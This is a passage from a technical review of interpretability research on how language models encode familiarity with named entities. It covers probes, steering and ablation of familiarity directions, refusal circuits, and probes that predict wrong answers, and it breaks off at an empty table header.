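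We would expect this increase if the score depends on exposure. Polish text mentions Polish athletes and towns much more often than general web text does, and it mentions the popular ones most. A model trained on Polish text is therefore more likely to process a well-known Polish writer differently from an obscure one.

#### Are answers about popular entities more accurate?

If popular entities are more familiar because the model has learned more about them, its answers about them should be more accurate. Brzezinka sampled five answers for each of 240 real entities per model and had Claude Opus 4.8 grade them. In Bielik 11B, the share of correct answers rose steadily from 0.06 in the least popular decile to 0.68 in the most popular. Each decile has only 24 entities, so the differences between neighboring deciles are imprecise, but the overall rise is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2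 regraded a fifth of the answers and agreed with about 90% of the original grades, and the trend for Bielik hardly changed.

The other models performed much worse. PLLuM 12B reached 0.43 in the top decile and was weak everywhere else, while Qwen3-14B reached only 0.16 in the top decile. Gemma's curve is misleadingly flat because the grader usually counted refusals as correct. Among the questions Gemma did answer, the share it got right rose from 0 in the bottom decile to 0.25 in the top one.

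Popularity could raise both familiarity and accuracy without the two being more closely linked. Brzezinka tested whether the familiarity score still helped to predict errors after accounting for page views and domain. It did in Bielik 11B (p = 0.013) and in Qwen3-14B (p < 0.001), though Qwen gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of its 240 entities. The score would give this result if it measured exposure better than page views do.

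### How much the decile results can support

Some of this gradation may come from training the probe with the three most popular deciles as its positive examples. Suppose a score ranked those three deciles above the other seven but ordered the entities within each group at random. If $q$ is the fraction in the upper group, the expected correlation is

$$\rho = 3q(1-q) = 3 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.63$$

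This is higher than Bielik 11B's 0.567, so the correlation by itself doesn't prove that familiarity rises gradually. The curve over the deciles is better evidence, because Bielik's average score also rises among the seven deciles that supplied no positive examples for training the probe. A simple split between popular and unpopular names would not produce that rise.

The choice of labels also cannot explain why the families differ. Brzezinka trained the probes for all twelve models in the same way, so the labels would have biased the Gemma and Qwen probes towards popular names as much as the others, but the gradation in those probes was close to zero.

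The statistical evidence for a difference between Polish-adapted and other models is weaker than its p-value suggests. Average gradation is 0.315 higher in the seven Polish-adapted models than in the other five. Of the 792 ways to divide twelve models into groups of seven and five, this division gives the largest gap, for a p-value of 1/792, or 0.0013. But this calculation treats the twelve models as independent, and models in the same family share training text and methods. With the four families as the cases, there are only six ways to choose which two count as Polish-adapted, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Brzezinka acknowledges this and puts more weight on the size of the difference. The two before-and-after pairs strengthen the case, although both descendants come from the same project and so are not fully independent either.

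The Polish page views are a further problem, because the musicians Polish readers look up most may be almost absent from Qwen's training text. Low gradation in Qwen therefore doesn't show that its familiarity is all-or-nothing. Its familiarity may vary with how often each name appeared in that text, while the test ranks names by how often Polish readers look them up. Sitelinks gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the choice of Polish page views is the whole problem. But the sitelink ranking also covers only Polish entities, most of which may be rare in Qwen's training text.

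Other evidence suggests that model size may matter more for more widely known names. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, page views correlated more strongly with the probability of an entity's name in larger models and in those trained on broader web text. That probability is only loosely related to a probe's score, but the result is a reason not to conclude from Qwen's flat results on Polish names that size has no effect on familiarity in general.

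### Why page views are both a weak predictor and a yardstick

Gottesman and Geva report that page views predict a model's knowledge poorly, but Brzezinka judges familiarity scores by how well they match page views. These positions conflict less than they seem to.

Part of the difference arises because KEEN uses raw page-view totals, which a few celebrities dominate, while Brzezinka uses rank correlation. Suppose five entities have 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 views, and a model answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the questions about them correctly. Accuracy rises with every step in popularity, but its Pearson correlation with raw views is only 0.76. Its Pearson correlation with the logarithm of views is exactly 1, and so is its rank correlation with views.

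Gottesman and Geva checked this by using the logarithm of popularity. KEEN still did better in every other case, but for Vicuna 13B's biographies, popularity's correlation with accuracy rose from about 0.36 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. The original figure therefore made popularity look much less useful than it was, at least for these biographies.

The comparison also favours KEEN because its weights were fitted to the model's own answers, while page views were not fitted at all. Page views are the same for every model, so they can't reflect what a particular model learned. They also can't reflect which questions the researchers asked, so two films with equal page views can have very different scores if one has an obvious genre and country of origin.

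Averaging explains much of the rest. Brzezinka's accuracy curve averages 24 entities per decile, which removes most of the variation between them. The curve can therefore show a clear trend even if the correlation for individual entities is weak. In Bielik 11B's top decile, 32% of answers are wrong, even though that decile has the highest average accuracy. Page views are good enough to test whether a familiarity score rises with popularity over a wide range, but they are a poor guide to whether a model knows a particular entity.

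They also limit how high gradation can go. Even a score that tracked training exposure perfectly would agree with page views only as well as exposure itself does, which for rare names is very poorly. Bielik 11B's gradation of 0.57 may therefore be quite close to the maximum for this set, but knowing how close would require counts from Bielik's training text.

### Counting exposure in the training text

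When a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often a name appears in it instead of relying on page views. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this for about 10,000 names and other terms. They counted how often each appeared in the roughly two trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models, took counts for GPT-J from a separate index, and compared the counts with how simply each model represents facts.

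Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should continue with "trumpet". Many non-linear steps lie between the vector $s$ for Miles Davis in a middle layer and the final vector $o$, from which the model predicts the instrument. For some relations, a single linear formula is a good approximation to all of them:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation. To test the formula, they used it to calculate a change to the vector for Miles Davis that would make the model answer "guitar" instead. The share of such changes that succeed is called causality, and a high value means the formula captures how the model retrieves this kind of fact.

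Causality correlated most strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text (0.82), and less strongly with how often the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) appeared at all. Average causality passed 0.9 once the subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, which had saved versions from different stages of training, these thresholds held early in training as well as at the end. This suggests that causality depends on exposure rather than on the model's general competence.

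Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, using measurements of the model to predict how often a term had appeared in its training text. They trained a predictor on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, which has different training text. For the objects of relations, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the gain was much smaller, with 49% compared with 41% for both alternatives.

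For single names, the estimates can be very good or very bad. The predictor estimated 59 appearances for Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, and the true count was 48. For Princess Diana, whose true count was 27,094, it estimated 5,826 from her relation to Prince William and 131 from her relation to Prince Harry. A familiarity probe at the end of a name gives one score for that name in a given prompt, so it could not produce two conflicting estimates in this way. The predictor's estimates reflect how well a model handles a relation, and only indirectly how familiar it is with either entity.

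Mozafari and colleagues focused more closely on single entities, but they asked the models about popularity instead of reading their activations. They used two OLMo models and the 2,000 entities whose names they had counted in the training text. In one test, the model rated each entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it repeatedly chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers combined these choices into a ranking. The table shows the rank correlations between the results of each test and the training counts, averaged over the five types of entity.

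| Measure | All entities | Least frequent entities |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 |
| Ratings, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 |
| Pairwise choices, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 |
| Ratings, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 |
| Pairwise choices, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 |

The last column is more informative because this set leaves out the middle of the range, which inflates the figures for all entities. Among the rarest names, the models' choices correlate with the training counts about three times as strongly as page views do. The models must therefore encode some graded information about how often even rare names appeared in training, although a correlation of 0.3 is still low.

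Brzezinka cites both studies as evidence that linear representations track how often a term appears in training. The study by Merullo and colleagues supports this claim. Mozafari and colleagues show only that information about term frequency reaches the model's answers, which leaves open where in the activations it is and whether a linear probe could read it. Kang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about activations. According to Cheang and colleagues, they found that entities that appear more often in training tend to have longer vectors.

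Both studies measure exposure more directly than page views do, but neither compares it with a familiarity score. The obvious next step is to train Brzezinka's probe on an OLMo model and compare how its scores and the exact counts rank entities. Researchers could also follow a single name through training, because *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes running counts of how often each entity had appeared in an OLMo model's training data by each saved checkpoint. If familiarity reflects exposure, a name's score should rise with its count.

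Anyone running such an experiment would have to decide what to count. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often a text refers to an entity by any name from how often it uses one particular form of the name. A footballer may appear thousands of times under his surname but rarely under his full name with a middle name. A probe's input is the vector for the form in the prompt, so its score could follow either count. Comparing scores for common and rare forms of the same person's name would show whether the model is familiar with the person or with a particular form of the name.

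## Whether the model acts on its own familiarity signal

A familiarity signal that a probe can read may still not affect what the model does, because later layers respond only to the parts of the residual stream that their weights pick out. Training sets those weights, first to predict text and then, in chat models, to produce the kind of answers developers want. If neither stage rewards admitting ignorance about a name, later layers may never learn to turn low familiarity into a refusal.

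### Models that never refuse

In the follow-up study, Brzezinka counted refusals by the largest model in each of four families. Each model was asked a question about each of 240 real and 80 invented Polish names, five times per name.

| Model | Refusals, real names | Refusals, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
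| Gemma-4-12B | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |

Probes separated real from invented names well in all four models, so three of them carried the information without acting on it in this way. The prompt may be partly responsible, because requiring a one-sentence answer discourages a model from saying that it doesn't know. But Gemma received the same prompt, and in the first study, which used the same wording, Brzezinka found that Gemma-4-12B refused all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones. The difference between the families therefore probably comes from how their developers trained them to answer.

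Even Gemma refuses questions about unfamiliar names only for some kinds of entity. It refused 52 to 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about real cities. A weaker familiarity signal for cities can't explain this, because in the first Polish set, dispersion separated famous from invented names better for cities than for athletes or musicians. Brzezinka attributes the pattern to a policy of caution about biographies. Another possibility is that questions about places are safer to answer, since "a village in Poland" is true of many obscure places and a model can guess it from the name.

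### Refusals that follow the score

Within a single type of entity, Gemma's refusals track familiarity to some extent. Gemma-4-12B refused to describe seven of the 42 famous athletes, and most of those seven were among the athletes with the lowest familiarity. At a layer Brzezinka had chosen for a different comparison, dispersion separated the seven from the other 35 with an AUROC of 0.955. This means that about 11 of the 245 pairs of one refused and one non-refused athlete were in the wrong order.

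Gottesman and Geva found a similar relationship with KEEN, their probe for how much a model knows about an entity. Vicuna 13B and Pythia 12B hedged on a larger share of questions about entities with lower KEEN scores, for example by answering "I don't know". They suggest that hedging may depend on features of the entity's vector similar to those KEEN uses.

The correlation between low KEEN scores and hedging would also appear in a model that hedges whenever its upper layers fail to find a strong candidate answer, even if no layer responded to familiarity. Obscure entities would have low KEEN scores and many hedged answers because the model knows few facts about them. The hedging would then depend on the missing facts rather than on a signal that the name is unfamiliar.

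A researcher can separate these explanations by keeping the question the same and changing only the part of the activations that indicates familiarity. If the model then refuses a question it used to answer, the change must have caused the refusal, because the name and everything the model learned about it in training are the same.

### Steering Gemma 2 with entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues made this kind of change in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They used their two sparse-autoencoder latents, one active on known names and the other on unknown ones. The model answered 100 questions about unknown entities while they added one latent's direction $d$ to the residual stream:

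$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the original vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. They made this change at the final entity token and at the tokens that close the user's turn, then counted answers containing standard refusal phrases.

Adding the unknown-entity latent brought refusals close to 100% for players, films, cities and songs, and made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it could lead the model to invent facts. For example, the model answered a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when steered with this latent, though it had refused the question without steering.

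These latents were present in the base model, before it had been trained to chat or refuse. Chat training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a representation that already existed. If Bielik's training never made that connection, that could explain why it almost never refuses despite having a strong familiarity signal.

The steering was strong. Ferrando and colleagues mostly used values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, which adds a vector about twice as long as the original one. The model's answers about the basketball player Leo Barnhorst change with the strength of the unknown-entity latent:

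| $\alpha$ | Answer to where he was born |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to such information |
| 400 | No information found about him |
| 500 | Calls him a professional soccer player |
| 1,100 | A garbled sentence about baseball |

The model first refuses at a strength of 200, but increasing the strength doesn't reliably make it refuse more. At 500, which is within the range used for the main test, it again states something false.

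#### Removing the direction

Adding a large vector shows that a direction can produce refusals. To test whether the model needs the direction for the refusals it already makes, the researchers removed it. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write anything along $d$:

$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

In this formula, $d$ is a row vector of length 1. Suppose each token has two numbers, $d$ = (0.6, 0.8), and some part of the model writes (5, 0). The amount along $d$ is 5 × 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along $d$. The subtraction doesn't change any component at right angles to $d$.

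After Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction, Gemma 2 2B refused far fewer questions about unknown entities. This is better evidence than steering provides that ordinary refusals depend on the direction, because removing it doesn't push the activations far beyond their usual range.

#### Weaker effects in larger models

The pattern was similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B already refused many questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so the researchers also tested that model on known entities. Adding the unknown-entity latent raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them, but adding the known-entity latent did not lower them. Three models from two families are too few to show whether size itself weakens the effect.

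Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". Without steering, "Yes" scored higher even for unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced the preference for "Yes" when the name was known, and adding the known-entity latent increased it slightly when the name was unknown. The same latents therefore affect the model's reports about its own knowledge as well as whether it answers, though those reports were unreliable even without steering.

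### How the latents change attention to the name

The researchers proposed a mechanism based on how the model retrieves facts. Each attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. In Gemma 2 2B, one head in layer 18 and another in layer 20 copy attributes from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the tokens they promote include "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA", and for the song "Boombastic" they include "reggae" and "Jamaican". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

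The amount of attention depends on how well a query vector at the last token matches a key vector at each earlier token. The model computes the key from the residual stream, so adding a latent at the name changes its key and can change the match. For example, suppose a head gives the name a score of 2 and four other tokens a score of 0 each. The softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention, and the name receives

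$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 4e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{11.39} \approx 0.65$$

If adding the latent lowers the name's score to 0, the name's share of the head's attention falls to 1/5, and the head copies much less information about the entity.

As predicted, when Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity latent at the name, attention to the name fell even for known entities, and adding the known-entity latent raised it even for unknown ones. They compared each latent with ten random ones on 100 prompts. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

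| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The weak result in Gemma 2 9B applies only to the top unknown-entity latent. The second-best one passed nine of the ten comparisons.

This supports a link between the latents and attention, but the link from attention to refusal is less certain. The attention tests in Gemma used a steering strength of $\alpha = 100$, well below that of the refusal tests, and at that strength the model still gave a birthplace for Leo Barnhorst. Nobody has shown that refusals would stay the same if attention to the name were held fixed during steering, or that reducing attention alone would cause refusals.

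Reduced attention also can't explain refusal by itself. It leaves the model with fewer facts, but a base model with few facts usually guesses, as when it places an unknown Brenda Johnston in Portland. Some other part of a chat model must turn missing facts into a refusal.

### A default refusal that familiar names suppress

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a candidate for that part in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with about 30 million features that are easier to interpret and play a similar role to sparse-autoencoder latents. They then traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt, and tested the resulting explanation by changing activations in the original model.

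Without the chat format, the model continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but in the chat format it apologises and declines to answer. The tracing showed that sports features promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly.

The "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active on almost any chat prompt, so refusal appears to be the default. They also receive input from features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features, which allows the model to answer "Basketball".

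When the researchers overrode the default by activating the "known" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features for Michael Jordan sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Michael Jordan, although it should have if those features promote refusal. The researchers also had to use activations far above those on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from those successes. These few cases therefore can't show how often the model uses this circuit.

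The circuit can also fail and produce a false answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. This blocked the refusal even though the model couldn't give a correct title. Strongly suppressing the "known" features eventually made it refuse.

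Those features were inactive for Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and the model said it could not confidently name a paper. Activating the features made the model invent one, and stronger activation had a stronger effect.

Lindsey and colleagues think their results agree with those of Ferrando and colleagues, but the two sets of features have somewhat different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent easily produced refusals, while the known-entity latent suppressed them only slightly. In Claude, activating the "known" features removed the refusal, but activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't produce one for Michael Jordan. The models may have learned different circuits, or each method may have found only some of the relevant features.

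### Dose and response in Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka measured how refusals change with the strength of steering, using 13 doses and the athletes from the first Polish set. At layer 30, Brzezinka added a multiple of the familiarity direction $d$ (famous athletes minus obscure and invented ones, scaled to length 1) to the vector $h$ at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \cdot \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}} \cdot d$$

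The model has 3,840 activations per token, and the square root of 3,840 is about 62. A dose of 8 therefore adds a vector 13% as long as $h$, and a dose of 24 adds one 39% as long. These changes are much smaller than those in Gemma 2, although Brzezinka made them at every token instead of only a few. A positive dose pushes towards "familiar" and a negative one towards "unfamiliar". The table shows the share of answers that were refusals, with one answer per athlete.

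| Athletes | No steering | Dose of +8 | Dose of −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

The refusal rate for famous athletes rose steadily to 100% as the dose became more negative. With a positive dose, the rate for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. The result held when Brzezinka sampled five answers per athlete instead of always taking the most probable token, with average refusal rates of 97.6% at the negative dose and about 2% at the positive one.

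#### What the random directions rule out

Any large enough change might disrupt the model, so Brzezinka also tried three random directions of the same length at each layer. None produced any refusals in Polish. Depending on the dose, 39 to 100% of the outputs were empty, repetitive, scrambled or not in Polish. The familiarity direction caused none of these problems at any dose.

This control rules out the possibility that any large change to the activations makes the model refuse, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is specific to familiarity. At the doses where familiarity steering made the model refuse every time, steering in random directions produced only broken outputs, which could hardly contain a refusal. A more informative control would use a direction that leaves the text coherent but has no obvious connection with familiarity, such as the difference between athletes and musicians.

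Like the probes, the familiarity direction may also carry information about popularity, existence or spelling, and any of these might contribute to the effect.

#### A separate direction for refusal

Among obscure and invented athletes, familiarity hardly predicted which ones the model would refuse to describe (AUROC about 0.6, with intervals that included chance). But at the same token in late layers, a probe trained to detect refusals reached 0.96 to 0.98. This is expected, because the last layers are already computing the first token of the answer.

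Brzezinka also built a refusal direction at layer 44 from the difference between refused and answered questions about these athletes. It points slightly away from the familiarity direction, with a cosine of −0.14, so familiarity steering does not work simply by pushing along the refusal direction. Steering against refusal at a dose of 12 cut the refusal rate from 0.73 to 0.36. Steering towards refusal raised the rate by only 0.05 to 0.07 for the unfamiliar athletes, who already drew many refusals, and had no effect for the famous ones.

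Steering along the familiarity direction had an effect even among unfamiliar names. Brzezinka had expected none, because the direction didn't predict refusals there. A direction can therefore control behaviour even where its natural variation explains little of it. One reason may be that familiarity varies too little among unfamiliar names to affect behaviour, while steering changes it much more.

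The best layer for steering may depend on the model and the task. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about visual input, steering how often a model declined to answer worked best at late layers. Steering towards abstention at a single layer raised the abstention rate on control items from 25 to 57% in a Gemma model, from 16 to 50% in LLaVA and from 11 to 60% in a Qwen model. This suggests that the models form the relevant information earlier but don't express it in their output.

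### Training a model to refuse

Steering has to be applied every time a model runs, but Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built a similar change into a model's weights in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question known if at least seven were right, or unknown if at least seven were wrong. These labels apply to questions rather than names, so the signal is broader than entity familiarity, although one of the three datasets was Ferrando and colleagues' entity set.

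They averaged the activations at the last question token for each group and calculated a target for every unknown question:

$$t(x) = a(x) + \alpha\,(\bar a_{\text{unknown}} - \bar a_{\text{known}})$$

Here $a(x)$ is the question's current vector and the two barred terms are the group averages. The target shifts this vector further from those of the known questions, and known questions get the opposite shift. The researchers then trained part of a single layer to produce these targets and left the rest of the model unchanged.

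The trained models wrongly attempted about 30 to 40% fewer unknown questions. With 640 training examples, the method matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods that used 12,800 examples. The training included no refusal text, so the later layers must already have been able to turn a larger difference between known and unknown questions into a refusal.

Training had mixed effects on questions that the models could answer:

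| Dataset | Refusals before | Refusals after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 18.2% | 19.9% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| TriviaQA | 7.9% | 7.3% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Ferrando and colleagues' entities | 8.9% | 6.8% | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Only PopQA shows a clear loss, of six percentage points in accuracy. According to the baseline figures, the model already refused some questions before training. The method might not work in a model that never refuses, because its later layers might not respond to the larger difference. Brzezinka could check this directly by testing whether familiarity steering can make Bielik, Qwen3 or PLLuM refuse, but hasn't yet done so.

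### Do ordinary refusals depend on familiarity?

Directions derived from familiarity can control refusal in several models, but that doesn't prove that these directions normally determine when the models refuse. Changing activations along them could affect refusal through a mechanism that the models don't normally use.

Brzezinka's experiment doesn't settle whether the model acts on its own familiarity signal. It covers one model and one type of entity, with 42 names in each group, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same names used to build it. Steering also continues at every generated token, so it could affect the wording of the answer rather than how the model processes the name. Brzezinka proposes either steering only at the final prompt token, with new names, or running a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third.

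The removal experiment in Gemma 2 2B comes closest to showing that the model acts on its familiarity signal, since it refused less often than usual once it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction. But the change applied to every token and layer, so it may also have disrupted other computations that use the direction. Ferrando and colleagues compared their steering with random latents but don't report a similar comparison for removal.

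*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a mediation analysis of a related signal, a model's confidence in its answer. Models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as alternatives such as the content of the question. The study excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained only 4% of the time, even when told that abstaining was safer than making an error.

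Kumaran and colleagues built a confidence direction for Gemma 3 27B from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. They added it to the activations at only 1.5 to 6% of the vector's length. Raising confidence made the model abstain less often and lowering it made the model abstain more often, mainly by shifting probability between the fifth option, which was to abstain, and the real answers.

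These small steering strengths make the result more convincing than most steering experiments, but the mediation analysis is partly circular. The model picks the option with the highest probability, so shifting probability towards the fifth option is almost the same as deciding to abstain. The confidence direction also came from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. A mediation test for familiarity would need an intermediate variable that researchers can measure separately from refusal, such as how much information about the entity reaches the end of the prompt.

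Any such test would also have to allow for other causes of refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives the square root of 27, but says it doesn't know when told to be a preschool student. The persona activates "I don't know" features even though the model has the knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds partly shared directions for refusals caused by ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety concerns. A direction that changes refusals about unknown athletes might therefore also change refusals unrelated to familiarity.

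A cleaner experiment would take questions about invented athletes and replace only the familiarity component at the final prompt token with its value for a famous athlete. This would keep the component within its natural range and avoid intervening on the generated tokens. If refusals then fell to the rate for famous athletes, the model's ordinary refusals would depend on that component. If refusals hardly changed, familiarity steering would be working through a mechanism that the model seldom uses when it isn't steered.

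## Predicting wrong answers before they are written

Even if a model doesn't use its own familiarity signal, a developer can, for example by running a web search whenever a question contains a name unfamiliar to the model. This helps only if the signal predicts errors. A familiarity probe can predict them indirectly, because models are usually wrong about names that rarely appeared in their training data. A developer can also train a probe to predict errors directly.

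### Training on right and wrong answers

A correctness probe is built like a familiarity probe, but its labels record whether the model answered each question correctly. Suppose a model gets Mozart's birthplace right but his wedding date wrong. The two questions have the same familiarity label but different correctness labels. A correctness probe can therefore learn that wedding dates are harder than birthplaces, which doesn't depend on how familiar Mozart is to the model. KEEN falls between the two kinds of probe because its label is the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly.

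Saurav Kadavath and colleagues did early work of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Kadavath's team trained Anthropic models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. The predictions were satisfactory but got worse on new kinds of task. The models were proprietary and the team released no code, so others could not repeat the work.

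Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, tested the open model Llama2-7B on 15 kinds of task, including question answering, translation and summarisation. They labelled an answer as good or bad only when three automatic quality measures agreed, which left out borderline answers. A small non-linear network predicted these labels from the model's activations at the last token of the query, with an average accuracy of 84%. Asking the model whether it could answer accurately was much less useful, because it almost always answered yes.

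The network did not transfer well between tasks. After training on question answering, it was 65% accurate on translation. After training on translation, it was 37.5% accurate on question answering, below the 50% expected from guessing.

In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues trained the same kind of network to distinguish 2020 BBC headlines, which were probably in the language model's training data, from headlines published in 2024, after the model's release. The network was right 80% of the time. Its training labels indicate exposure rather than correctness, so this second network is closer to a familiarity probe.

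### From trivia to cities and birth years

A correctness probe that has learned only which trivia topics are hard should fail on other subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a difference-of-means direction from trivia questions and applied it unchanged to questions about cities' countries, notable people's birth years, Olympic gold medallists' countries and maths problems.

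They compared the direction with two alternatives. The text-only predictor is a logistic regression trained on the same trivia answers. Its input is the question, which an OpenAI embedding model converts into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and it has no access to the activations of the model under test. For stated confidence, they asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly, from 0 to 100%. The table shows the range of AUROC over the six models.

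| Test questions | Direction | Text-only predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| School maths problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

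On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the direction in five of the six models. A more flexible text-only predictor, based on decision trees, beat the direction in all six, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.90. The direction beat the text-only predictor on cities and birth years in every model, and on medals in every model except Qwen 2.5 7B, where the direction scored 0.586 and the text-only predictor scored 0.622.

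Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that the question's text does not. The transfer results support this, but the methods differ in both their inputs and the complexity of their classifiers. The difference of means is simpler than logistic regression, which is simpler than the decision trees. The simplest classifier did worst on trivia and best on cities and birth years, and the most flexible did the opposite, so some of the advantage in transfer may come from simplicity. Applying the difference of means to the embeddings would separate the two explanations.

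The direction is close to useless on school maths problems, so it does not measure correctness in general. It may partly measure familiarity. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, the highest-scoring right answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring wrong answers included one for A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Milne is famous, so a measure of familiarity would also be high for him. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" scored even lower than those they attempted and got wrong.

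Ferrando and colleagues looked for a similar signal in a single sparse-autoencoder latent. They used the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2, left out every question it refused, and read the activations at the last token before the answer. For each latent, they compared its average activation before right answers with its average before wrong ones:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_{\text{right}}^2}{n_{\text{right}}} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2}{n_{\text{wrong}}}}}$$

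Here $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers in each group. Dividing by the square root keeps a latent from ranking highly just because its values vary a lot. They judged each candidate latent by its worst result across entity types, as they had with the entity latents. The test didn't include basketball players because the model refused to answer almost all questions about them.

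The best latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on sentences about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to respond to missing information in general rather than specifically to unfamiliar names.

### Familiarity compared with disagreement among answers

Another way to predict errors, which takes more compute, is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers with the same meaning and applying the entropy formula from the dispersion measures to the share of answers in each group.

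Suppose a model describes an obscure footballer five times, and calls him a goalkeeper in three answers, a striker in one and a coach in one. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed.

Brzezinka compared semantic entropy with the familiarity probe and several other detectors on the 240 real entities of the second Polish test. An entity counted as an error if most of the model's five answers about it were wrong. The probe was still the one trained on real and invented names, not on right and wrong answers. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

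| Method | Available | Bielik 11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
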